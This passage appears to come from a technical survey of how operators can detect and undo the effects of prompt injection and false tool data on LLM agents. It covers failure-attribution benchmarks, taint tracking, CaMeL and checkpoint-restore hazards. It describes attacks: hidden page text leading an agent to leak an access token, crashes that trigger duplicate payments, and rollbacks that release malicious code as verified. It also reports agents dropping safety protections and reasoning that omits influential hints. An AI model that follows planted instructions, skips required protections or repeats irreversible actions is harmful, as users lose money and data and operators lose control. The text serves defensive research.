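Each experiment so far examines one or two stores. Shah and Kathrotia found no benchmark that combines prompt injection, lossy summaries, loss of source and incomplete cache rollback in a single chain. A researcher could fill this gap by giving a purchasing agent the false data sheet, stopping it after the order, and copying the stopped agent several times. All the copies would have the same corrected data sheet and no open order.

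In each copy, the researcher would clean every store except one.

| Store left uncleaned | What the cleaned version would contain |
|---|---|
| KV cache | Computations on the cleaned transcript only |
| Summary | A new summary of the cleaned transcript |
| Long-term memory | No entries derived from the false sheet |
| Workspace files | Files from before the attack, plus unaffected later work |
| Sub-agents | A corrected brief and an empty context |

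Each copy would then receive the same new order for parts. Let $q_i$ be the share of runs in which the agent chooses B when only store $i$ is uncleaned, and $q_{\text{clean}}$ the share for an agent that never read the false sheet. The difference

$$\Delta_i = q_i - q_{\text{clean}}$$

measures how much influence that store can preserve by itself. One more copy would have every store cleaned. If that agent still chose B more often than the clean one, either one of the cleaning methods had failed or the agent had a store that the researcher didn't know about.

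On a commercial service, the researcher can't choose which cache the model uses, but can repeatedly send the same cleaned transcript both in the session where the agent read the false sheet and in a new session under a separate account. If the agent chose B more often in the old session than in the new one, by more than chance could explain, the service would be keeping some of the deleted influence. An effect as strong as the one in Phi-3.5-mini would show up within a few runs, while a weak one could take hundreds.

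Even a good result would apply only to the service as tested, since a provider can change its caching without telling customers. A record from the provider would be stronger evidence. Shah and Kathrotia propose that every rollback produce a record with identifiers for the restored transcript, memory, environment and cache, and a flag if the server doesn't reveal the state of its cache. An auditor could use this record to check directly whether the model had continued from a cache that matched the cleaned transcript.

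## Can the manipulated step and its consequences be found?

To restore a checkpoint, an operator has to know when the manipulated result arrived. Selective repair also requires a list of the later steps that depend on that result. Finding the result is easy if someone reports that an attacker altered B's data sheet, because the operator can search the tool log for the step where the agent opened the sheet. But a buyer who knows only that 800 parts are defective has to work backwards through the transcript, where the false figure looks like any other.

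### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers call finding the agent and step responsible for a failure "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents, of which 126 are short runs by automatically assembled teams and 58 are mostly longer runs by Magentic-One, a hand-built system. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

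The label marks the earliest mistake whose correction would have rescued the run. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that would follow if someone corrected step $t$. For a failed run, the step to find is

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for this step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. GPT-4o named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once (53.5% of the time), and the right step most often when it read one step at a time (14.2%). A random guess finds the step in 19.1% of the short runs and 4.2% of the long ones. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

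The score for naming the agent is of little use to an operator. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One runs but the right step in only 6.9%.

 Knowing that the web-browsing agent was at fault still leaves the operator with every step that agent took.

Two methods from 2026 do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, which starts where the failure became visible and traces back through the information that each step used. A language model then goes forward through those steps, noting where an error entered, spread or disappeared. A separate pass detects loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges which correction would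 have rescued the run. With GPT-4o, EMFA found the right step in 50.0% of the short runs and 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% and 29.3% for another graph-based method, using Claude Opus 5.

Part of this progress comes from newer models. The original step-by-step method reaches 42.4% and 25.9% with Claude Opus 5, but never exceeded 25.5% and 8.8% with GPT-4o.

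Even so, an operator who relied on the best of these methods would get the wrong step almost half the time in short runs and about two-thirds of the time in long ones. A restore only needs a checkpoint from before the origin, so a guess that is slightly too early can still work. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labeled step in 43.1% of the Magentic-One runs when it read the whole log. Selective repair tolerates less error because it has to start from the bad result itself.

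### Doubtful labels and planted errors

Some of the remaining error may be in the labels. In a study of failed multi-agent runs, Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace 88 of the Who&When failures to their origin. The model placed the origin before the labelled step in 37 cases and after it in 11. The origin was typically 18% of the way through the run. When it came before the labelled step, the agent's plan usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. Nobody checked how far people would agree with the model's annotations.

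Wang and colleagues also found a problem that doesn't depend on the annotation. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark attributes the failure to an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25, so a method can score well by attributing the crash to an agent that didn't cause it.

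In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show that a high score can be misleading. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. Most of the agents in their customer-service runs had given up, and the labelling convention places that kind of failure near the end. Replay confirmed a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did about as well as chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind, and several published methods still beat it.

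A manipulated result avoids part of this problem because it enters the run at a definite step. But the older benchmarks contain few comparable cases. Wang and colleagues classified only one of their 95 origins as a fault in the agent's environment, and most of the others were the agents' own bad decisions or inventions.

Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark described in *ReCast* (2026), comes closer. Its creators injected one controlled error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know where each failure began. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), attribution methods score close to the maximum on the single-agent runs. This is encouraging for an operator with one purchasing agent, although an attacker has more reason than a researcher to make the error look ordinary.

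### Walking back from a suspected drift

El Hamraoui and colleagues built their recovery system for agents that have strayed from the user's task, for example because of a planted instruction. A small 2-billion-parameter model reviews the run backwards from a suspected starting point. At each step, it decides whether the agent was still pursuing the task. If not, it lists any changes the agent made and checks the documentation to see whether they can be undone. It stops after several on-task steps in a row. If the agent only read things while off task, the system rolls the transcript back to before the agent strayed. If the agent changed anything, the system refers the case to a person.

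The test used 40 tasks in AppWorld, with an inserted instruction to do a different, read-only task. Under this attack, a GPT-4o agent completed none of the original tasks without recovery and 27.5% with it. It completed 35.3% when there was no attack. The same small model recovered nothing before it was trained for recovery. In a harder version, the planted text stayed in place after the rollback, so the system also had to warn the restarted agent. The agent then completed 35.0% of tasks, compared with 42.5% without an attack.

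The system needs a separate detector to supply the suspected starting point. It also looks for steps that don't serve the user's task, which is the wrong test for false data. The purchasing agent compared suppliers and ordered parts as the user asked, so a backward review would probably find no step that departed from the task.

### Passing labels from one value to the next

Once the operator knows the origin, the remaining problem is to find its descendants. Security researchers have long used taint tracking for this in ordinary software. The software labels data from an untrusted source and passes the label on to everything computed from it. If $L(x)$ is the set of sources behind value $x$, and the program computes $z = f(x, y)$, then

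$$L(z) = L(x) \cup L(y).$$

This works because each calculation in a program has explicit inputs. But if $f$ is a language model, its input is the whole prompt, so everything the agent writes after opening B's sheet gets the sheet's label. The software could instead pass the label on only when it recognises the original text, but it would then miss anything the model had reworded, such as "B is reliable and cheapest", which shares almost no text with a table of defect rates.

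*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called NeuroTaint. It examines the log of a finished run and checks each sensitive action, such as sending an email, against the untrusted sources that could have influenced it. It stores the labels with the agent's memory entries to follow information from one session to the next.

NeuroTaint first looks for exact copies of the source's text in the action, then for overlapping wording and similar meaning. If none of these connects the source to the action, it replaces the source's content in the agent's history with something neutral and prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still have acted the same way. This can detect a source that changed the agent's choice even when none of its text appears in the action.

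Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content influenced the agent's action in half of the scenarios. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, an earlier system that mostly checks whether a path exists from an untrusted source to the action.

| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
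| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Share of influences found (recall) | 93.5% | 54.0% |

NeuroTaint found every case in which the source's wording survived. It found 88.2% of cases recognisable only by meaning, and 92.5% of those in which the source affected only the agent's choice. Most misses involved text that the agent had reworded repeatedly or retrieved from memory later. Most false alarms arose when the action concerned the same topic as the source, or when the model could have produced the content without the source.

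These results are good, but the task is easier than a rollback. Cai and colleagues created the benchmark themselves, and its labels record whether influence reached a particular action. For a rollback, an operator needs to find every affected item, including notes that no action has used yet. NeuroTaint also starts its check from an action, so the agent's failure to open C's sheet would never trigger a check.

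NeuroTaint's recall also depends on the agent. It fell to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the scenarios instead of GPT-4.1 mini, partly because the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached the action, which left nothing for NeuroTaint to find.

### Removing the input and running the step again

Counterfactual re-execution tests dependence more directly. The operator removes or replaces the suspect input, reruns a later step, and compares the results. If the agent finds the same delivery address without reading B's sheet, the address doesn't depend on the sheet.

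Since the agent's output can vary by chance, the exact comparison is between probabilities. Let $c$ be the prompt at step $v$, and $c_{-r}$ the same prompt with result $r$ replaced by neutral text. The direct influence of $r$ on $v$ is

$$I(r \to v) = \mathrm{TV}\big(P(v \mid c),\; P(v \mid c_{-r})\big),$$

where TV is again the total variation distance.

This test can give the wrong answer if other descendants remain in the prompt. Suppose the operator removes B's data sheet but leaves the agent's comparison of suppliers. The agent still orders from B, so the order seems not to depend on the sheet. To avoid this, the harness has to work forwards from the origin and remove each descendant it finds before testing the next step.

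Testing every step takes many model calls. In the earlier 1,000-step run with an altered document at step 205, the harness would need about 800 extra calls, roughly as many as restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work. But testing would let it keep the steps that turned out to be sound.

Re-running each step only once would also produce false alarms. If each of the 770 unaffected steps has a 2% chance of coming out differently at random, the harness will wrongly mark about 15 of them. It could instead run each step three times and mark it only if at least two results differ from the original. This would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about one, but it would require 2,400 calls and miss a manipulation that changes a step only occasionally.

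An operator with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate how much less likely the recorded action becomes when a passage is removed, without repeated sampling. *Causal Armor* (Kim, Wallis and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of measure to detect prompt injection. After a successful injection, the user's request no longer decisively supports the agent's action. False data wouldn't produce that pattern in the supplier example, because the user did ask for an order from the cheapest supplier.

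NeuroTaint and EMFA use less compute by having a model predict what would have happened instead of running the agent again. NeuroTaint's questions average 457 tokens. But the predictions can be wrong, and both systems' benchmarks score them against human-assigned labels rather than real re-runs.

### What the agent writes about its reasons

Reading the agent's reasoning to see which sources it mentions would take much less work, but could miss sources that influenced the agent. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

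Later work suggests that the problem depends on how much reasoning the hint requires. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, its reasoning almost always revealed the hint.

An operator can therefore trust the record of a difficult calculation more than the stated reasons for a simple judgement. If the agent has to combine many figures to find B's total, its written work will probably show where they came from. But it can conclude that B seems dependable without mentioning the data sheet. Both studies used models from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

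A step may cite the manipulated result without depending on it, but this only causes unnecessary work. It is worse when a step depends on the result without citing it, because a harness that relies on citations will leave the affected step in place.

### Recording where every value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that records what each value depends on while the agent works, so nobody has to reconstruct it later. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A second model extracts information from untrusted documents but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the sources of each value, and checks security rules before each tool call.

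For the supplier example, the program might look like this:

```
best = infinity
for s in suppliers:
    if s.price < best:
        rate = extract_defect_rate(open_sheet(s))
        total = s.price + 30 * rate
        if total < best:
            best, winner = total, s
order(winner, 10000, delivery_address)
```

The first model wrote this program before anyone opened B's sheet, so the attacker can't have influenced it, and the operator can keep it. The software's records connect the false defect rate to B's total, the winner and the order, but not to the delivery address. The line that compares C's price with the best total also shows why the agent skipped C. The software would have to log the skipped branch as well as the executed ones, because a sheet the agent never opened produces no value to label.

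After correcting the rate to 8%, the operator could run the program again from that point. Most of the program is arithmetic, which gives the same result every time, so only the second model's extractions could vary. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to prevent attacks, and using it for recovery is untested.

The design reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL has particular difficulty when the user asks the agent to carry out instructions in a document, such as a to-do list, because it has to write the program before reading the list. The reduction could be larger in research or debugging, where each result often determines what to do next.

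CaMeL also doesn't stop false data. The program is supposed to use the suppliers' defect rates, so it computes $9.84 from B's 0.8% and orders from B without breaking any rule. A rule against orders that depend on suppliers' documents would block every order in this task. The records help only after someone discovers the figure is false.

The records are also less precise if the program gives the second model too much to decide. If the program asked that model to read all three sheets and choose a supplier, the answer would depend on all three, and the records couldn't show which figure determined the choice.

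### A test with known descendants

To compare these methods, researchers need runs in which they know both the manipulated result and everything it changed. Who&When Pro labels the origin, and Cai and colleagues' benchmark labels whether influence reached an action. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) comes closest to providing both with CausalBench, a set of partly real runs with labeled causal links between steps.

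*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* studies planted instructions. In one example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a code-hosting site. Hidden text on the page leads the agent to create an access token and send it to an attacker, through a series of steps that each look normal. The paper reports that its system recovers a high share of the links in such chains. A test for rollback would also need to include false data, as well as consequences outside the chain that leads to the harmful action, such as a memory entry or an unopened data sheet.

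A researcher could save an agent's state just before a tool result arrives, then continue the run many times with the true result and many times with a false one. Step 40 in one run may correspond to step 43 in another, so the researcher would compare named items rather than step numbers: documents opened, values stored, messages sent and decisions made. An item counts as a descendant of the false result if it differs between the two groups by more than chance can explain. For some tasks, the agent could run a program like CaMeL's, which would give exact labels. The methods being tested would receive only the ordinary log.

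The test should include manipulations that don't change the final answer, because they can still put a false entry in the agent's memory. Who&When Pro leaves these out because it keeps only injected errors that turn a successful run into a failed one. Some runs should also contain an altered result that affects nothing, to identify methods that report a harmful step in every run.

If $D$ is the set of true descendants and $F$ the set that a method marks, the two scores are

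$$\text{missed} = \frac{|D \setminus F|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{wrongly marked} = \frac{|F \setminus D|}{|F|}.$$

The supplier example has seven descendants, and two simple methods give different kinds of error.

| Method | Missed | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the order and anything that contains "0.8%" or "9.84" | 3 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Mark everything from the moment the agent opened B's sheet | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

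The second method looks better here only because the run is short. In the 1,000-step run, it would wrongly mark about 770 of 800 steps. Neither method finds the missing defect rate for C.

Researchers should report the two scores separately because the errors have different consequences. A wrongly marked step leads to an unnecessary re-run, while a missed one can lead the agent to order from B again. A missed item can also hide everything derived from it, as in the MemoRepair tests. If a method misses almost nothing, even when the manipulation is false data that the agent has reworded, an operator can use it for selective repair. Otherwise, restoring a checkpoint from before the origin is safer.

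## Is it safe to let a restored agent continue?

Suppose the operator restores the purchasing agent to a checkpoint from just before it opened B's data sheet. The restored copy is clean, but restoring it changes nothing outside the agent. Since the checkpoint, the buyer may have approved a purchase and the agent may have paid B a deposit, and B's sheet may still be wrong. If the agent continues, it could pay twice, rely on an approval it has already used, or read the same 0.8% figure again.

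### States that never existed together

A checkpoint usually covers only part of what an agent relies on. *Safe to Resume?* models the situation after a restore as a combination of three parts, which in simplified notation are

$$\hat{X} = (S_k,\; S',\; W_r).$$

$S_k$ is the state the checkpoint saved at step $k$, $S'$ is the agent's unsaved state after the restore, and $W_r$ is the outside world at the time of the restore. Each can be correct on its own even if the three never existed together in any valid run.

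The paper calls the missing requirement execution continuity. Anything that matters for security and survives the restore, such as an approval or a test result, must still be consistent with the history that justified it. A restore can break this rule by creating a state that no uninterrupted run could reach, or a plausible state that allows a forbidden next step, such as a second payment under a one-time approval.

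The paper describes five ways this happens. To measure how common they are, the researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B), chosen from 12 they had examined. In each run, they restored one checkpoint at random.

| Failure | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits part of the agent's state | An agent records that a deployment file passed its checks. After a crash, the record returns but the file comes from an old, unchecked template. | 67.2% |
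| The restored parts come from different steps | An agent fixes a security flaw and records that the tests passed. The restore brings back that record with the unfixed file. | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored list of people who may receive sensitive documents includes someone who has left the company. | 11.4% |
| A repeated step turns out differently | A random selection of tests finds a defect. After the restore, another selection misses it, and the agent releases the software. | 67.7% |
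| The agent has no record of an outside action | An agent creates a login credential and crashes before recording it. The restored agent creates another, and the first stays active. | 2.3% |

These percentages measure hazards rather than successful attacks. The researchers used a broad definition, counting a changed state as relevant to security if it could alter the task's outcome. However, they also built attacks from 30 of the confirmed failures, and all 30 worked. The last failure was rare mainly because few test tasks involved outside services, so it would matter more for an agent that places orders.

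E2B saves files and running programs together, so it had neither of the first two failures. It still had some of the other three, because no copy of a sandbox can include a bank or a mail server.

The researchers also demonstrated three complete attacks, none of which required a forged checkpoint. In one, an agent in Hermes removed malicious code from a repository, which then passed a security check. A rollback restored the malicious code but kept the passing result, so the agent released the code as verified. In another, an agent in Cline had permission to set up mail forwarding on a test mailbox. After a rollback, it repeated the request while the mail service was set to a real mailbox, and the service forwarded real mail.

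The third attack, in LangGraph, produced two payments under one approval. The first went through, but the step failed before LangGraph recorded the payment. After the restore, the invoice still appeared approved and unpaid, so the agent paid it again.

Recording the payment earlier doesn't solve this. If the harness records a payment before making it and then crashes, the restored agent will skip the payment even though it was never made. The researchers tested both orders on 96 workflows with payments, messages and other outside actions, interrupting each one between the action and the record. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first.

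### A repeated payment that looks new

An idempotency key should let the bank recognise a repeated payment, but only if the agent sends the same key again. *ACRFence* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference and the transfer succeeds. A receipt service that Bob controls then returns a faulty reply, which crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent to its state before the transfer. When the agent retries, it writes a slightly different request with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new transfer and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

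In a small test with Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a second payment, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. Though small, the test shows that the restore caused the repetition. Setting the model to always choose its most likely token isn't a reliable fix, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

One-time approvals cause a similar problem. A restored agent may hold an approval it has already used but have no record of using it. Both attempts to reuse such an approval succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals.

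*ACRFence* proposes software that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the software returns the old response without repeating the action. If it differs in substance, for example because it names another recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. If the request relies on an approval that has already been used, the software warns the agent first.

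The researchers tested the attacks but have not yet built the defence. They acknowledge that the second model could misclassify a request and that an attacker could deceive it. An idempotency key that the harness stores outside the checkpoint would avoid some of this guesswork.

The log would also have to include reversals. Suppose B's true defect rate is 1.5%, which makes B the cheapest supplier after all. The operator has cancelled the first order, and the restored agent correctly orders from B again. If the log didn't show the cancellation, the software could treat the new order as a duplicate and return the old confirmation, leaving the buyer with no parts.

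*ACRFence* also lists at least 45 reported problems with tool side effects across 12 agent frameworks, ranging from one each for OpenHands and Vercel AI to at least eight for LangGraph. Popular frameworks attract more reports, and some of the cases involve ordinary retries rather than restores, so the counts don't show which frameworks are safer. But none of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

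A system that handles one restore correctly may still fail when several happen together. *Resume Means Resume* tested several processes resuming the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the action that a person had approved only once. An optional check now lets one process continue and blocks the others before they run any step.

### Agents that drop protections while recovering

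A restored agent may also skip safety steps it followed the first time. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose protective tools fail partway through a task. For example, an agent may have to scan a file for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner stops working, the agent might find another scanner, stop, or upload the file unscanned.

In one experiment, seven models attempted 12 kinds of task involving files, uploads and databases. When the protective tool was made to fail, agents dropped a protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs. When tools were made to fail at random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a check of the final result would have missed the problem.

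The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 runs in which the protective tool failed, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped them from the start in 25 of 36. Agents also lost protections in a third of the runs with no induced failure, so recovery is only part of the problem.

Telling the agent that a protection is missing doesn't reliably stop it. In a second experiment with four models and 1,296 runs, some agents could use a tool to check whether a protective step had actually succeeded. In 68 runs, the tool correctly reported that it had not, and the agent still kept planning the unprotected operation.

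These agents were recovering from failed tools, not from a restored checkpoint. But an operator who blocks B's altered sheet creates a similar situation, because the agent can't get a document it needs. A careless agent might then order from B without knowing its defect rate.

Ma and colleagues built a defence called ARGUS, which attaches the required protections to the action instead of to a particular sequence of steps. For example, an agent can use any scanner, but it can't upload a file unless trusted software has evidence that a scan succeeded. That evidence applies only to the exact contents and destination, so the agent must scan the file again after editing it. ARGUS checks again immediately before the upload.

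In a separate test, agents lost protections in 97 runs without ARGUS and in none of the 576 scheduled with it. A check that the agent can't bypass should achieve this, but it protects only the operations that developers have connected to it. Blocking alone often left work unfinished. When tools failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if it also explained how to meet the requirements.

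An approval can expire between the restore and the action. In scripted tests, a version of ARGUS that didn't recheck approvals accepted all 112 operations that relied on outdated approvals. A version that checked the current approval just before each action rejected all 112 and still allowed legitimate recovery.

### Proving that a restore is safe

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that decides exactly whether it is safe to restore a checkpoint, save one, fork a run into alternatives or merge branches. In the paper's example, an agent buying one laptop for a school saves a checkpoint, receives approval for one purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. If it then returns to the checkpoint to consider another supplier, it must not request the approval again or pay both suppliers.

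The algorithm needs a record that the agent can't alter, containing four kinds of information:

- the structure of the task and the results it must still be able to achieve
- which tool calls refer to the same real action
- what the system has already authorised, and how far each branch has progressed
- which rules apply to a call that is under way when the restore happens

Removing any of these can change the correct answer. For instance, even a complete list of calls and approvals doesn't show whether a restored request to approve "purchase 42" refers to the approval already given or needs a new one. *ACRFence* would have a language model judge this from the wording, whereas Zheng and colleagues require it to be stated in the record.

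The algorithm starts with the set $B_0$ of all ways to finish the task without breaking the rules. It then removes any way of finishing that could leave another required result stranded. If $y$ is a sequence of calls that completes the task, the next set is

$$B_{i+1} = \{y \in B_i : \text{at every point in } y, \text{ each result still possible can be completed within } B_i\}.$$

A result is still possible if the calls so far could be the start of some sequence that reaches it, even if the rules forbid the remaining calls. The algorithm repeats the removal until nothing changes. If any sequences remain, they include every safe way to continue. If none remain, the software rejects the restore and produces a proof that there is no safe way to continue.

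Two plans that are safe separately can fail when combined. Suppose a software team must be able to make both a normal release, which requires approval before deployment, and an emergency release, in which deployment comes before a report. If the agent deploys first, the normal release can only finish with a late approval, which the rules forbid, so the algorithm removes the emergency sequence. The team then has no way to make an emergency release, so the algorithm also removes the normal sequence and rejects the combined plan.

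Zheng and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the checker's central logic and the rules for running it. The proofs assume that every tool call passes through trusted software, and that this software has a finite list of the possible calls before it checks a restore. These assumptions suit a purchasing process better than open-ended research, where the agent may not know which tools it will need. The number of possible call sequences can also grow exponentially.

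The guarantee covers authorisation and required results, but not whether what the agent reads is true. If the school's rules allow one payment to any listed supplier, the algorithm will allow that payment even if it is based on a false data sheet.

### The altered source may still be there

Restoring an agent doesn't correct the source that misled it. In *Safe to Resume?*, the attackers' tools and services remained available after the rollback. In *ACRFence*, Bob could cause another crash after the second payment and receive a third payment.

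No published experiment seems to measure how often a restored agent adopts the same false data again when it rereads the source, but the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied provide indirect evidence. An AI model judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Those faults were mostly accidental, but they show that the cause of a failure can easily remain after a restore.

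Repeated restores also give an attacker repeated chances. If an agent follows a planted instruction in 10% of readings, and the readings are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in five readings is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

An attacker who can edit the text between readings may do better than this.

After a restore, the harness can reread a source or reuse the result in its log. Reuse is sensible for results the operator trusts, because an attacker may have altered their sources since. But correcting the sheet doesn't remove B's 0.8% from the log, so the harness has to discard that entry and check for copies in the agent's long-term memory.

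The operator can block all defect rates that B supplies until an independent source confirms them. Blocking only the exact text of the altered sheet is a weak defence, since changing one character would defeat it.

### A procedure for resuming

These findings suggest the following procedure, which nobody has yet tested as a whole.

1. Stop the agent and its sub-agents, and suspend their access to outside services. Keep the incident record where the agent can't read it.
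2. Correct the altered source. If nobody knows the true value, block the source and mark the value as unknown. Remove the false result from logs that the harness might reuse.
3. Restore all of the agent's own stores to the same step before the manipulated result, and rebuild the KV cache.
4. List every outside action since that step, using the services' own records where possible. Decide whether to keep or reverse each one, and record the outcome.
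5. Mark used approvals as used. Repeat any check whose subject may have changed, such as a security scan or a list of recipients.
6. Resume one copy of the agent with outside actions on hold.
7. Release an action only when trusted software confirms that it isn't an unintended repeat, has a current approval and has the required protections.
8. If the agent goes wrong again for the same reason, stop it and refer the case to a person.

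The operator should deal with the source of the manipulated result before restoring the agent, because some harnesses restart an agent automatically. The operator should also check the records of the services the agent used, since the agent's log may omit an action that happened just before a crash. If a service can't confirm whether a payment went through, the operator should hold any similar payment until someone finds out.

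In the supplier example, the operator corrects B's sheet, restores the agent and records that B's order was cancelled. The agent reads 8%, opens C's sheet and tries to order from C. If the buyer had approved only one purchase, the software must not assume that it can reuse that approval because B's order was cancelled. The buyer has to confirm that the approval applies to C or give a new one.

An operator with little at stake could skip some steps. For example, an agent that only writes summaries may have no outside actions to list. But it could still read the altered source again, so step 2 applies to almost every agent.

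### Testing the procedure

A researcher could test the procedure with simulated suppliers, a bank and an approval service, each keeping its own record of every request. The agent would read B's false sheet, place an order and pay a deposit. The researcher would then interrupt it, restore it and let it continue. Some interruptions should fall between an action and its record, because randomly timed ones would rarely test that gap.

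The test would compare a plain restore, the full procedure, versions of it missing one step, and a clean run. After the restore, B's sheet would be correct in some runs and unchanged in others. In a third group, an attacker who knows the procedure could alter the sheet again or tamper with a different document.

A run would count as unsafe if the services' records showed an unintentionally repeated action, an action without a valid approval or required protection, or an order based on a false figure. The researcher would also have to count the tasks the agent completed, since an agent that never acts would have a perfect safety record. With the full procedure, the agent should complete nearly as many tasks as in the clean run when the true defect rate is available. When it isn't, stopping to ask the buyer should count as correct.

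Even a test with no unsafe runs can't rule out rare failures. The 576 runs with ARGUS, for example, are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing it for each type of interruption would take that many runs of each type.

If leaving out a step never increases the number of unsafe runs, operators can probably drop that step. If the full procedure fails only when the attacker can still alter the sources the agent reads, operators should keep the agent stopped until those sources are secure.
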